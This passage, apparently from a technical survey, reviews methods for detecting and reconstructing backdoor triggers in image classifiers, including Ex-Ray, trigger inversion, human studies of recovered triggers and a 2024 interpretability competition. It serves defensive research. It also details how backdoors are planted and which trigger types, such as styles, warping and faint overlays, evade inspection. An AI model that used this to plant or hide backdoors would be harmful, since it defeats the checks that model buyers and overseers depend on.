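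They tested for natural triggers directly in Round 11, using 256-by-256-pixel images of traffic signs. For both clean and backdoored networks, they optimised patches of three sizes, placing them either in the background or on the sign. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5 to 15 per cent of it, a similar share to the planted polygons. Background patches 48 pixels wide worked on most images in nearly every network, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Background patches 16 pixels wide typically worked on fewer than 20 per cent of images.

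Patches had similar success rates on clean and backdoored networks overall, except that some small patches on signs did unusually well on the backdoored ones. Of the patches that worked more than 80 per cent of the time on a source class with a planted trigger, 73 per cent sent images to the attacker's chosen class, and most of them looked like the trigger. When the evaluators set aside all patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, the difference between clean and backdoored networks disappeared. Apparently none of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

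The content of a patch mattered more than its presence. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost never worked on more than 10 per cent of images. Plain black patches on signs sometimes did better, presumably because they hid part of the sign.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers did not appear to distort the programme's scores. But only one of the 108 clean models in Round 11 was on the list of widely misjudged models, so the patch tests provide little evidence about rounds in which false alarms were common. The 80 per cent figure is also not a general upper limit for natural triggers, because the pattern from the clean face network in *Isolate Trigger* worked on 90 per cent of images.

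Some natural weaknesses would not appear in any synthesised patch. The evaluators trained a network to identify facilities in satellite photographs. Its error rate on military facilities differed by about 14 standard errors between pictures taken from 8 to 9 am and those taken at other times. The evaluators tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the result, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

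### Comparing the neurons that a trigger uses

Liu and colleagues developed a method, Ex-Ray, that checks the patterns another scanner finds. They assume that a natural trigger works through the same neurons that normally distinguish the source class from the target class, while a planted trigger works through different neurons.

The method splits the network at a late layer. Let g be the part up to that layer and h the rest, so that g(x) is the set of feature maps for an image x. A mask M gives each feature map a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means copying the whole map from another image. For a source image x_s and a target image x_t, the method looks for the smallest mask that satisfies two conditions:

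- h((1 − M) · g(x_s) + M · g(x_t)) gives the target class.
- h((1 − M) · g(x_t) + M · g(x_s)) gives the source class.

Swapping the selected feature maps between the two images must also swap their classes. The method requires both changes because a patch can work by hiding features of the source class instead of adding features of the target class, and copying the maps in only one direction can miss this.

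Ex-Ray then goes through four steps:

1. Find a mask M₁ that separates clean source images from clean target images.
2. Find a mask M₂ that separates the source images from the same images with the candidate trigger added.
3. Add up the smaller of the two masks' values for each feature map, and divide by the total of whichever mask is smaller.
4. Call the trigger natural if the result exceeds a set threshold.

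Suppose a layer has five feature maps and M₁ is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0.5). If M₂ is (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0), the overlap is 1.5 and the smaller mask also totals 1.5, so the ratio is 1 and the trigger looks natural. If M₂ is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0.5), the overlap is 0.5 out of 2.5, or 0.2, and the trigger looks planted. Because the search for masks is partly random, Ex-Ray also tries each mask in the other's place. If both still swap the classes of more than 80 per cent of images, it classifies the trigger as natural. It classifies a network as clean if all of its candidate triggers are natural.

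Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to ABS and got these results for patch triggers:

| Networks tested | Backdoored networks detected, ABS alone | with Ex-Ray | False alarms, ABS alone | with Ex-Ray | Accuracy, ABS alone | with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI Round 2 (276 backdoored, 552 clean) | 254 | 198 | 218 | 19 | 71% | 88% |
| TrojAI Round 3 (252 backdoored, 504 clean) | 235 | 200 | 208 | 46 | 70% | 87% |
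| TrojAI Round 4 (143 backdoored, 504 clean) | 137 | 105 | 355 | 53 | 44% | 86% |
| ImageNet (7 backdoored, 17 clean) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 71% | 100% |

Accuracy rose by 17 to 41 percentage points across all the tests, including those that used image filters as triggers. The reported gains were 25 per cent for Neural Cleanse and 2 to 15 per cent for a third scanner.

Part of the gain for ABS comes from its baseline setup, in which the researchers used generous size limits so that it would miss few backdoors. They tuned the combined method's settings on the networks that TrojAI released for training, then submitted it for testing on separate networks kept on IARPA's server. On those networks, the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.89 in Round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in Round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in Round 4.

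Ex-Ray also discards real triggers. In Round 2 it removed 199 false alarms but lost 56 of the 254 backdoored networks that ABS had detected. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, which may not suit a buyer who is more worried about an attack than about rejecting a good network.

Ex-Ray's result for the horse watermark could depend on which horse pictures the inspector uses. If the pictures carry the watermark, the neurons that respond to it help to separate horses from dogs, so Ex-Ray may treat the watermark as a natural feature. If the inspector took the pictures and they have no watermark, those neurons don't help to separate horses from dogs, and Ex-Ray may flag the same watermark as planted.

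### Whether any test could settle the question

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the attack or the data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A trigger is a feature in this sense, because an image either contains it or doesn't.
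2. An attacker can choose any feature, including a rare one that already occurs in the data.
3. Nobody has a formal description of how natural images are distributed, so nothing in the data marks the attacker's feature as foreign.

To illustrate the second premise, they pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the correct labels in place. Adding a hat to pictures of other things then made the network more likely to output "cat". They also found a trigger that required no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet network output "tennis ball". Earlier research had found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made networks more likely to output "deer".

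Two identical collections of photographs could contain the horse watermark, one by accident and the other because an attacker uploaded the watermarked pictures. Identical training on the two collections would produce identical networks, so examining a network could not reveal whether the watermark was planted. An investigator would need outside evidence, such as who uploaded the pictures.

This rules out a test that works against every possible attack, but many attacks are less subtle. The yellow square had to outweigh the evidence for a stop sign during training, whereas a natural cue in correctly labelled pictures never has to outweigh evidence for another class. That may be one reason TrojAI's planted triggers worked more reliably than the natural ones its evaluators found. Tests that rely on such differences can be useful, although an attacker can evade them.

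Khaddaj and colleagues choose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let P(k) measure how firmly networks give images with a certain feature their training labels, when exactly k of the training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more example:

strength(k) = P(k + 1) − P(k)

The argument for the assumption starts from the attack's success. A trigger doesn't work on a network trained without poisoned examples but works well on one trained with all of them, so P must rise steeply at some number of poisoned examples in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one first.

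They checked the assumption in eight settings on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the poisoned data. In seven settings, the strength measure separated poisoned examples from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. One of these seven had a weak backdoor that reduced accuracy on triggered images only from 87 to 76 per cent.

In the remaining setting, the AUC was 0.61. Half the poisoned examples were enough to teach the network the backdoor, so adding more had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30 per cent of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99. The researchers could find this problem because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a defender would not know this.

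The assumption is reasonable for ranking features by how dangerous they are, but less so for deciding whether an attack took place. A steep rise in the trigger's curve doesn't mean that every other curve is flatter. The paper's example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, which a network learns quickly from a few pictures. A clean training set also has a strongest feature, but all eight training sets in the paper's tests contained a backdoor. The defence removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples, whether or not they contain a trigger. It might well remove the watermarked horses and improve the network, but that wouldn't show that anyone had attacked the network. The defence also needs the training set, which someone inspecting a finished model doesn't have.

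### Whether the recovered pattern must look like the trigger

Even in an attacked network, patterns other than the planted trigger can work. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, averaged each network's output over noisy copies of its input, as SmoothInv later did. They then looked for suspicious patches of colour in pictures that misled the smoothed network, and made new triggers from these colours or from cut-outs of the patches. On ImageNet and TrojAI networks, the new triggers worked about as well as the planted ones or better. The patches usually had similar colours to the planted trigger, unless the trigger was random noise.

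They argue that anyone with access to a backdoored network, not just the attacker, can therefore control it. They report that the method did not break clean classifiers. A plain colour patch that changes the predicted class of many images may therefore be better evidence of a backdoor than a heavily optimised pattern, which can work in clean networks too.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that an attack becomes unreliable when the trigger's appearance or position differs from those used in training. This is consistent with the discovery of alternative triggers, because a search can look for changes that preserve the part of the trigger the network uses, while an arbitrary change may destroy it.

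Many researchers concluded that the search did not need to recover an exact copy of the trigger if it identified the right target class. Wang and colleagues had disabled a trigger by retraining with a pattern that looked quite different from it. *Isolate Trigger* also acknowledges a result that supports this view. Once the defender knows the target class, retraining with random images in place of the trigger can cut the attack success rate to below 30 per cent. Even after that large reduction, a backdoor that works a quarter of the time could still be dangerous.

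*Isolate Trigger* nevertheless argues for reconstructing the trigger exactly, because newer attacks hide triggers among the ordinary features of an image. Suppose an attacker makes a face network label Leonardo DiCaprio as Hugh Jackman when a trigger is present. A search for the features that make the network answer "Hugh Jackman" may return Jackman's facial features instead of the trigger. The paper suggests this happens because the network spent far longer learning faces than learning the trigger. In its tests on faces, Neural Cleanse tended to produce facial features.

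One method pushes each image away from its own class instead of towards a chosen target, then records which class the classifier assigns it. This reduces the influence of the target class's ordinary features and avoids a separate search for every class. A second stage uses a small clean network to narrow down where the trigger could be. When the trigger was a stripe pattern covering the whole image, the full method identified 99 per cent of target classes on digits and 83 per cent on traffic signs, compared with 11 and 10 per cent for Neural Cleanse.

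To support their claim about repair, the researchers compared each recovered pattern with the planted trigger, where a pixel difference of zero means a perfect copy. They then retrained the network with the recovered pattern and tested the backdoor again:

| Planted trigger | Average pixel difference | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, two corner patterns | 0.003 | 0.04% |
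| Digits, one corner pattern | 0.005 | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs, one corner pattern | 0.022 | 0.13% |
| Faces, coloured square overlapping the face | 0.071 | 0.22% |
| Digits, stripes over the whole image | 0.229 | 2.17% |
| Traffic signs, stripes over the whole image | 0.290 | 2.60% |

Closer copies did go with better repairs, but each row of the table is a different attack, and the two worst results are both for stripes, which may be harder to remove. A fairer test would repair the same network several times, using copies of varying quality. Even the worst copies reduced the success rate to below 3 per cent, so the table is weak evidence that repair needs an exact match. An exact match seems to matter more when the inspector wants to know what the trigger is. In the face network with the coloured square, Neural Cleanse's pattern worked 99 per cent of the time, but an inspector who saw facial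 features in it would not have known to look for a square.

Having the exact trigger may not be enough to repair a network either. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) retrained networks on images with the planted trigger and the correct labels. For most types of attack, the trigger's success rate fell close to chance, but other patterns often still activated the backdoor. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a published repair method cut the planted triggers' success rates to between 8 and 21 per cent, but alternative patterns succeeded on 74 to 87 per cent of images. The researchers conclude that finding any pattern that activates a backdoor is enough to detect it, but removing one trigger doesn't remove the backdoor.

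These figures are less direct evidence that backdoors survive than they appear, because the researchers made a separate pattern for each image, and changes tailored to a single image can also mislead clean networks. To tie their patterns to the backdoor, they searched for ones that shift the network's internal activity in the same direction as the planted trigger. Because they selected for that shift, finding it doesn't independently confirm that the patterns use the backdoor. Running the same search on clean networks would show how much of the success depends on the backdoor.

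## Whether people can recognise the trigger in the picture

An inspector who wants to search the training photographs for a trigger, or warn drivers about a sticker, has to recognise something in the recovered pattern. In most of the studies so far, the researchers comparing the recovered pattern with the trigger already knew what the trigger was. Casper and colleagues (2023) tested people who did not know the triggers. They planted 12 triggers in one network, made pictures with nine synthesis methods, and asked 1,000 participants to pick out the triggers.

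### Twelve planted triggers

The network was a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers planted the backdoors by training the network for two more passes over a poisoned version of ImageNet. They chose the target classes at random and picked triggers that most people would recognise. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Four of the triggers are patches, which are pictures of 64 by 64 pixels pasted into images of 224 by 224. The researchers poisoned one image in 3,000 with each patch. They varied its colours, added noise, put it in a random place and blurred its edges, so that the network could not simply learn to spot a sharp-edged rectangle.

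Four more triggers are styles. An algorithm called style transfer redraws a whole photograph with the colours and textures of another picture, such as a close-up of elephant skin. The poisoning rate was again one in 3,000.

The last four triggers are natural objects, and for these the researchers changed only the labels, not the images. For example, they used a detector to find training photographs that contained a fork, and changed some of the labels to "cicada". They relabelled about one image in 1,500 for each object, and chose objects that are not themselves ImageNet classes.

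| Trigger | Type | Source class | Target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% |
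| Wood grain | Style | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural object | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any | Mobile phone | 37.2% |
| Doughnut | Natural object | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Four of the triggers work on only one source class. To train the network this way, the researchers paired each poisoned image with a correctly labelled image that had the same trigger but came from another class. For example, the network is trained to classify a wallet with a green star as an orangutan, but to classify anything else with a green star correctly.

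Each method produced 100 pictures for each trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. They then ran ten surveys with 100 people each, one for each of the nine methods and one with pictures from all of them. Nobody took more than one survey. Each question showed the pictures for one trigger and asked which of eight options they resembled, so a random guess would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. The options were images for patches and styles, and words for natural objects.

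### Drawing the patch with a generator

Earlier sections covered five of the nine methods. One is TABOR, the trigger search with extra penalties by Guo and colleagues. The other four are versions of activation maximisation, applied to either the target class's logit or neurons inside the network, using either a Fourier parameterisation or a pattern network.

The sixth is the adversarial patch, which starts as random pixels. The method pastes the patch at random positions on many images and adjusts its pixels to raise the probability of the target class. A total variation penalty keeps the patch smooth.

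Robust feature-level adversaries do the same with a generator in place of the pixels. If G(z) is the patch that the generator draws from the numbers z, the search looks for the z that minimises

average of [−log P_y(x with G(z) pasted on it)] + λR(G(z))

where y is the target class and R is a regulariser. The average runs over many images x, many positions and random distortions of the patch. The numbers z are activations inside the generator, its latent code. In the surveys, Casper and colleagues called this version RFLA-Perturb.

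A second version, RFLA-Gen, adjusts the generator's weights instead. The first version yields one patch per search, but after RFLA-Gen has adjusted the weights, the generator produces a new adversarial patch from every random input. An inspector can therefore generate hundreds of candidates quickly and keep the best. The two versions produced visibly different patches.

Both methods assume that the trigger is local, that it works in many positions, and that the generator can draw something like it. TABOR searches over pixels and assumes much less about what the trigger looks like, so its search can end in speckle. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which introduced a later contest on this benchmark, draws the same contrast. The organisers expected strong assumptions to help because they had made all the triggers recognisable to people. Strong assumptions would lose that advantage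 if an attacker chose a patch of random dots.

### Finding a photograph that does the same job

Even a clear picture from a generator can mislead. A patch that looks like a fork may work because of some detail of its texture that a person would not notice. The ninth method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), therefore ends with real photographs:

1. Make ten synthetic patches with a feature-level search.
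2. Run them through the network under inspection and record the activity of the layer just before the logits.
3. Do the same for 265,457 small natural images from existing collections.
4. Take the 300 natural images whose activity is most similar to that of any synthetic patch, leaving out any image for which the network itself ranks the target class among its ten most likely classes.
5. Paste each of the 300 on 50 source images, and keep the ten that raise the target class's probability most.

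Step 4 uses the cosine similarity from the section on class visualisation, but gives more weight to synthetic patches that fool the network more and to neurons that respond consistently across the ten patches. A neuron's weight is 1 − s/m, or zero if that is negative, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its activity. For example, with three patches, a neuron with activities of 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8 would get a weight of 0.9. A neuron with activities of 0, 0 and 3 would get zero, because only one patch activated it.

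Step 4 discards pictures of the target class, which would work for an uninteresting reason. The filter isn't perfect, and one search for patches that turn a hippopotamus into an Indian elephant returned African elephants. Some other searches returned photographs with nothing obvious in common, or with too much in common. For one pair of dog breeds, several of the images had brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass in common, and nobody could tell by looking which of these mattered.

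SNAFUE can find a trigger only if the collection contains something like it, and even then it may miss it. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection and repeated the search, the correct trigger reached the top ten in two of the four cases.

A successful photograph isn't proof of a backdoor either. Casper and colleagues also ran SNAFUE on a smaller network, a ResNet-18, as a general search for weaknesses. They tried 5,000 pairs of classes that the network often confuses. For 963 pairs, the best photograph made the network assign at least half the source images to the other class. These photographs are natural triggers, as described in the previous section. Natural triggers were much rarer between unrelated classes. In 100 searches for photographs that make the network classify an item of clothing as a vehicle or other street object, only one photograph out of 1,000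 worked on at least half the images. An inspector should therefore be more suspicious of a photograph that links two unrelated classes.

### What people recognised

The table shows the percentage of participants who chose the right trigger. The figures for each type are averages over its four triggers.

| Pictures shown | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
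| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target class, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, pattern network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Target class, pattern network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No single method led people to the right answer half the time on average. The two feature-level methods and SNAFUE had the highest averages, mostly because people did well on natural-object triggers. The adversarial patch method and RFLA-Perturb have the same aim and differ mainly in that the first adjusts pixels and the second adjusts a generator. People recognised patch triggers about equally often with both, at 48 and 51 per cent, but they recognised 25 per cent of natural-object triggers with the adversarial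 patch method and 80 per cent with RFLA-Perturb. This fits the idea that a generator helps when the trigger resembles the photographs it was trained on.

Parameterisation mattered just as much for class visualisation. With a Fourier parameterisation, people did no better than guessing. With a pattern network, the same logit gave pictures from which 97 per cent of participants recognised the smiley emoji, 75 per cent the clownfish and 73 per cent the green star. But only 1 per cent recognised the strawberry, so a pattern network doesn't guarantee success on patches. An inspector who tried class visualisation with Fourier pictures alone might have given up on a method that works fairly well. (These pictures also needed no clean images at all, unlike those from the patch searches.)

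Visualising neurons inside the network was less useful than visualising the target class. Casper and colleagues chose the neurons by running ordinary validation images through the network, doubling each neuron's activity in turn, and taking the ten whose doubling raised the target class's logit most. They suggest that networks usually recognise a feature through several neurons acting together, and that pictures of single neurons contain many irrelevant features.

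The choice of neurons may also have worked against the method. These neurons feed directly into the logits, so doubling a neuron's activity a raises the logit by w · a, where w is its weight. A neuron that responds only to the trigger, like those Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign networks, has an activity near zero on ordinary images. Doubling it barely changes the logit, so this test would not select the neuron an inspector most wants to see. Some of the searches also failed and returned grey images, so the low scores are partly due to the software.

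TABOR did badly, although Guo and colleagues had designed it to find triggers. Casper and colleagues first reproduced its published results on small triggers, then adjusted its settings for ImageNet, but its pictures still looked essentially like random noise. Guo and colleagues had also found large and complex triggers difficult. Although TABOR can identify a target class, it is little help on this benchmark to someone who wants to know what the trigger is.

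No method revealed the style triggers. The patch searches produce a local pattern, whereas a style changes the whole image. Class visualisation can always change the whole image, and TABOR was allowed to for these triggers, but neither showed people the right texture. TABOR's 27 per cent was the best score on styles, but Casper and colleagues suspect that it came from noise that happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones.

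The triggers of stronger backdoors were not easier to recognise. The style triggers worked on 82 to 100 per cent of images, but people could not identify them. The natural-object triggers worked on only 31 to 43 per cent, yet people shown all the pictures identified them 81 per cent of the time. The type of trigger evidently affected recognition more than the strength of the attack did, although some of the difference may come from the survey, which gave the answer choices as words for the natural objects and as images for the other triggers.

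Showing people the pictures from all nine methods gave the best average, 49 per cent, but the gain over RFLA-Perturb was not statistically significant. The methods complement each other. With RFLA-Perturb's pictures, 98 per cent of participants identified the fork, compared with 1 per cent with RFLA-Gen's, while for the strawberry the figures were 10 and 69 per cent. If an inspector could pick the most revealing method for each trigger, the average would be 72 per cent. That figure is optimistic because it takes the best of nine scores after the fact, but it suggests that people who see all the pictures are partly misled by the ones that failed. For the strawberry, only 35 per cent were right when they saw all the pictures, about half as many as with RFLA-Gen's alone.

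### How much the survey proves

People who see nothing useful in a picture tend to pick the same thing, whatever the noise looks most like, so the 12.5 per cent baseline is wrong to assume that they choose evenly among the eight options. TABOR's pictures, for example, led 45 per cent of participants to the jellybeans but only 1 per cent to the fork. With about 1,200 answers per survey, evenly spread guesses would land within two points of 12.5 per cent almost every time, so TABOR's 18 per cent would count as strong evidence of success by that standard. Casper and colleagues reject that reading. A better baseline would come from showing people pictures made from a network without the backdoors, with the same eight options.

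Choosing from eight options is also easier than an inspector's task, which is to name the trigger without a list. Someone who sees a reddish lump with specks may pick "strawberry" from the list even if they would never have thought of it themselves. But an inspector doesn't have to be right the first time. They can test a guess quickly, for example by pasting a photograph of a strawberry onto some images of wolves and checking how the network classifies them. A picture that suggests five possibilities could therefore be good enough if one of them is correct.

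The bigger difference is that the researchers told every method which class to examine. For the four triggers tied to a source class, they also ran the patch searches on images of that class. An inspector who doesn't know the target has 1,000 classes to check. At ten pictures per class, a single method would produce 10,000 pictures, nearly all for classes that no trigger targets. There would be far more if the trigger also depended on a source class. The surveys included no pictures for untargeted classes and no "none of these" option, so they don't measure how often people would see a trigger where there is none. The natural triggers in the previous section suggest this could happen often.

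The benchmark has only 12 triggers, which limits how reliably it can rank the methods. With a hundred participants per survey, each percentage is accurate to within about ten points, but scores for the same method range from near zero to near 100 across triggers. RFLA-Perturb's average of 47 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points if we treat its triggers as a sample of all the triggers an attacker might have chosen. The benchmark can separate methods that work from methods that hardly do, but a different set of 12 triggers could easily change the order of the top four.

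Casper and colleagues say that networks tend to learn planted backdoors as unusually strong associations, so they may be easier to find than ordinary faults. They also say it isn't clear how far a bad score on this test shows that a tool has no value.

### The 2024 competition

The benchmark's authors then invited others to beat the 49 per cent. In a contest that ran from September 2023 to March 2024, entrants sent in ten pictures, or other material such as text, for each of the 12 triggers. The organisers showed them to 100 contractors with eight options per question, as before. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' results page, ranks four entries:

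1. RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues.
2. FEUD, by Moore and colleagues.
3. TextCAVs, by Nicolson.
4. Prototype Generation, the form of class visualisation by Tagade and Rumbelow.

The winning method built on RFLA-Gen and, like it, fine-tunes a generator to draw patches that push images into the target class. It set a new record of more than 49 per cent, beating the previous record, which came from the pictures of all nine methods together. The organisers still considered it hard to help people diagnose backdoors reliably.

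FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion), a method from the TrojAI programme, tries to make a pattern recognisable by redrawing it as a more realistic image. Reese and colleagues describe three stages. First, FEUD synthesises an adversarial patch, with penalties that keep it smooth, high in contrast and unlike the target class. Moore and Shriver, in their instructions for the software, ask the user for five typical images of the target class, which the search uses as examples of what to avoid. Next, a captioning tool built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, describes the patch in words. Last, a diffusion model redraws the patch to fit the description. Diffusion models learn to turn noisy images into realistic ones, so this step makes a blurry patch look more like a photograph.

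The percentages that Reese and colleagues report for FEUD average 45, or 59 for patches, 13 for styles and 63 for natural objects. That is slightly below RFLA-Perturb's result from 2023, so the second-best entry in the competition did not improve on the best earlier method. (Different people took the two surveys, and the gap is small.)

FEUD's caption for the clownfish patch mentioned a clownfish in the water, and 92 per cent of participants chose correctly. The caption for the green star was also right, but only 45 per cent of participants chose correctly. For the jaguar style, the caption described a dog standing in the grass with a toy. The target class was the vizsla, a breed of dog, so the search had apparently produced an image of the target class despite the penalty for doing so. For the apple, the caption described someone holding a blue and green object, and only 3 per cent recognised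 the apple. With RFLA-Gen and with SNAFUE, at least 96 per cent recognised it.

In FEUD's last stage, the diffusion model will draw a convincing picture of the wrong thing if the caption is wrong. Redrawing can also remove whatever made the patch work, so an inspector should test both the original patch and the finished picture on the network.

TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures. It builds on TCAV, the concept-based method from Adebayo and colleagues' user study, which needs example images of each concept. TextCAVs takes the concept's name, turns it into a list of numbers with CLIP, and translates that list into a direction v in one of the inspected network's own layers. The class's sensitivity to the concept is then

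∇S · v

where the gradient of the logit S is taken with respect to that layer's activity. Because a concept costs only a word, an inspector can try thousands. This avoids TCAV's main weakness for this task, that someone has to suspect the right feature first, but the trigger still has to be something that a word on the list describes. A style such as wood grain has a name, while a particular arrangement of coloured squares does not.

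### Four triggers that nobody had announced

The entrants knew the 12 main triggers while developing their methods, so they could see whether a change made the pictures look more like the triggers. The four secret triggers, all natural objects, were a fairer test. They were also harder in one respect, because entrants had no options to choose from. The organisers offered $1,000 for each, and entrants could submit one guess per trigger.

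| Secret trigger | Target class | Attack success rate | RFLA-Gen2 | TextCAVs | FEUD | Prototype Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

FEUD's wrong answer was a basket. A fifth entrant, Nguyen, used SNAFUE and identified one of the four. All four leading entries named the chair, even though its backdoor worked on fewer than one image in five. This is encouraging, because some detectors in earlier sections lose accuracy when a backdoor works this rarely, yet people could still name the object.

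These guesses look much better than the survey results, possibly in part because natural objects were already the easiest type. RFLA-Perturb reached 80 per cent on them in 2023, so three or four out of four is about what one would expect. Another possible reason is that the guessers had built the methods and could make as many pictures as they liked before deciding. Contractors ranked Prototype Generation's pictures last of the four entries, yet its designers named three of the objects. An expert with time to experiment may get far more out of these methods than a contractor who sees ten pictures once.

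The rules for the secret triggers also allowed any method, including comparison with a clean version of the network, which a real inspector may not have. The organisers made the network by retraining a standard ResNet-50, and the original is public, so anyone can run the same method on both and compare the results. Suppose that the "lawn mower" logit has a sensitivity of 0.9 to "grass" and 0.4 to "spoon" in the suspect network. The inspector would look at grass first and find nothing wrong. If the clean network's figures are 0.9 and 0.1, the differences are 0 for grass and 0.3 for spoon, so the inspector would look at spoon first.

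The same subtraction would help with pictures. A patch search can look for a pattern that works on the suspect network but fails on the clean one, which steers it away from the ordinary features of the target class. Zhao and colleagues found that patterns from backdoored networks did not work on clean ones, which suggests that this would isolate planted triggers well. The comparison is possible for someone who downloads a retrained version of a well-known public model, provided that the public model is itself clean, but usually not for someone who buys a model that a vendor trained from scratch. Success with a related clean model is also weak evidence of how well the method would work without one.

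### Letting another model read the pictures

If people have to look at 10,000 pictures for each network, a program that could read the pictures would save them a lot of work. Casper and colleagues gave CLIP the same multiple-choice questions as people. Its average confidence in the right answer was between 6 and 21 per cent, depending on which method made the pictures. Spreading its confidence evenly across the options would have given 12.5 per cent. People did better and were more consistent.

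They also tried to automate the last step of SNAFUE, in which someone looks at ten photographs and says what they share. A captioning model called BLIP described each photograph, and ChatGPT (version 3.5) summarised the ten captions. This worked for sets of photographs of cats and of children. For a set of black and white objects that the network misclassified as killer whales, the summary included the objects but not their colours, which seemed to be what mattered. For a set that shared parallel lines, ChatGPT found no theme.

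This second failure arose partly because BLIP captioned each photograph separately. It could not identify what the photographs had in common, so it left out details such as stripes on a shirt or bars on a window. ChatGPT received only the captions and could not recover those details. A model given all ten pictures at once would avoid this problem. The captioning and language models in these tests are also several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to what current models could do with the same pictures.

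Even a better reader would depend on the picture. In *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion*, Mirzaei (2025) argues that searches over pixels often end in adversarial noise, which makes the recovered triggers hard to interpret and causes false alarms on clean networks. DISTIL instead searches through a diffusion model and needs no clean data. FEUD uses its diffusion model only to redraw a patch after the search, so it can't correct a search that has settled on noise or on the target class. Using the diffusion model during the search could steer it towards a recognisable trigger, but like feature-level adversaries, this approach assumes that the generative model can draw the trigger.

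## Which kinds of trigger can be found

Class visualisation can reveal a trigger if some picture containing it scores highly for the target class. Trigger inversion also requires a single restricted change that works on many different images. A small yellow square meets both conditions, but an attacker can choose a trigger that fails one or both.

Six properties most affect whether a trigger can be found: how much of the image it covers, how strongly it changes the pixels, whether it is the same in every image, whether it works on every source class, whether the target class has other triggers, and whether the trigger resembles the target class's ordinary features.

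The table shows how these properties apply to the main types of trigger. An overlay blends a second picture faintly into the whole image. Warping shifts the pixels slightly, as if the image were printed on rubber and stretched. An image-dependent trigger is a new pattern that the attacker's software computes for each image.

| Trigger | Class visualisation | Search for a small pattern | What an inspector could look at |
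|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Can show it, unless ordinary features crowd it out | Works if the patch is small | The patch |
| Natural object | Can show a typical example | Hard with pixels, easier with a generator | A picture of the object |
| Colour filter or style | May show colours or textures | Fails, because the whole image changes | A photograph before and after |
| Faint overlay | May show it at higher contrast | Fails with a limit on area, can work with a limit on strength | The overlay, amplified |
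| Warping | Has no picture to show | Can't copy it, but may find a substitute | A photograph before and after, with little visible difference |
| Image-dependent | Has no fixed pattern to show | Fails unless the patterns share something | A different pattern for each photograph |
| Source-specific | May mix the trigger with features of the source class | Works on images of the source class | Whatever the trigger itself allows |

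### Size and strength

A faint overlay fits Neural Cleanse's formula, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, exactly, because the mask m has the same low value at every pixel and Δ is the blended picture. The search could recover this overlay, but the penalty on mask size steers it away. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, an overlay at 20 per cent strength has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target class once the trigger was larger than a 14-by-14 square, which has a mask size of 196, so it would probably miss this overlay too.

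Whether a trigger counts as small depends on the measure. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ten attacks change an image. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a simple patch changed the image by 13 in total and by up to 0.81 at a single value. An overlay changed it by 230 in total, but by no more than 0.19 at any one value. A search that penalises the total change favours the patch, while a search that limits the largest change favours the overlay. An inspector who doesn't know the type of trigger therefore has a reason to run both searches.

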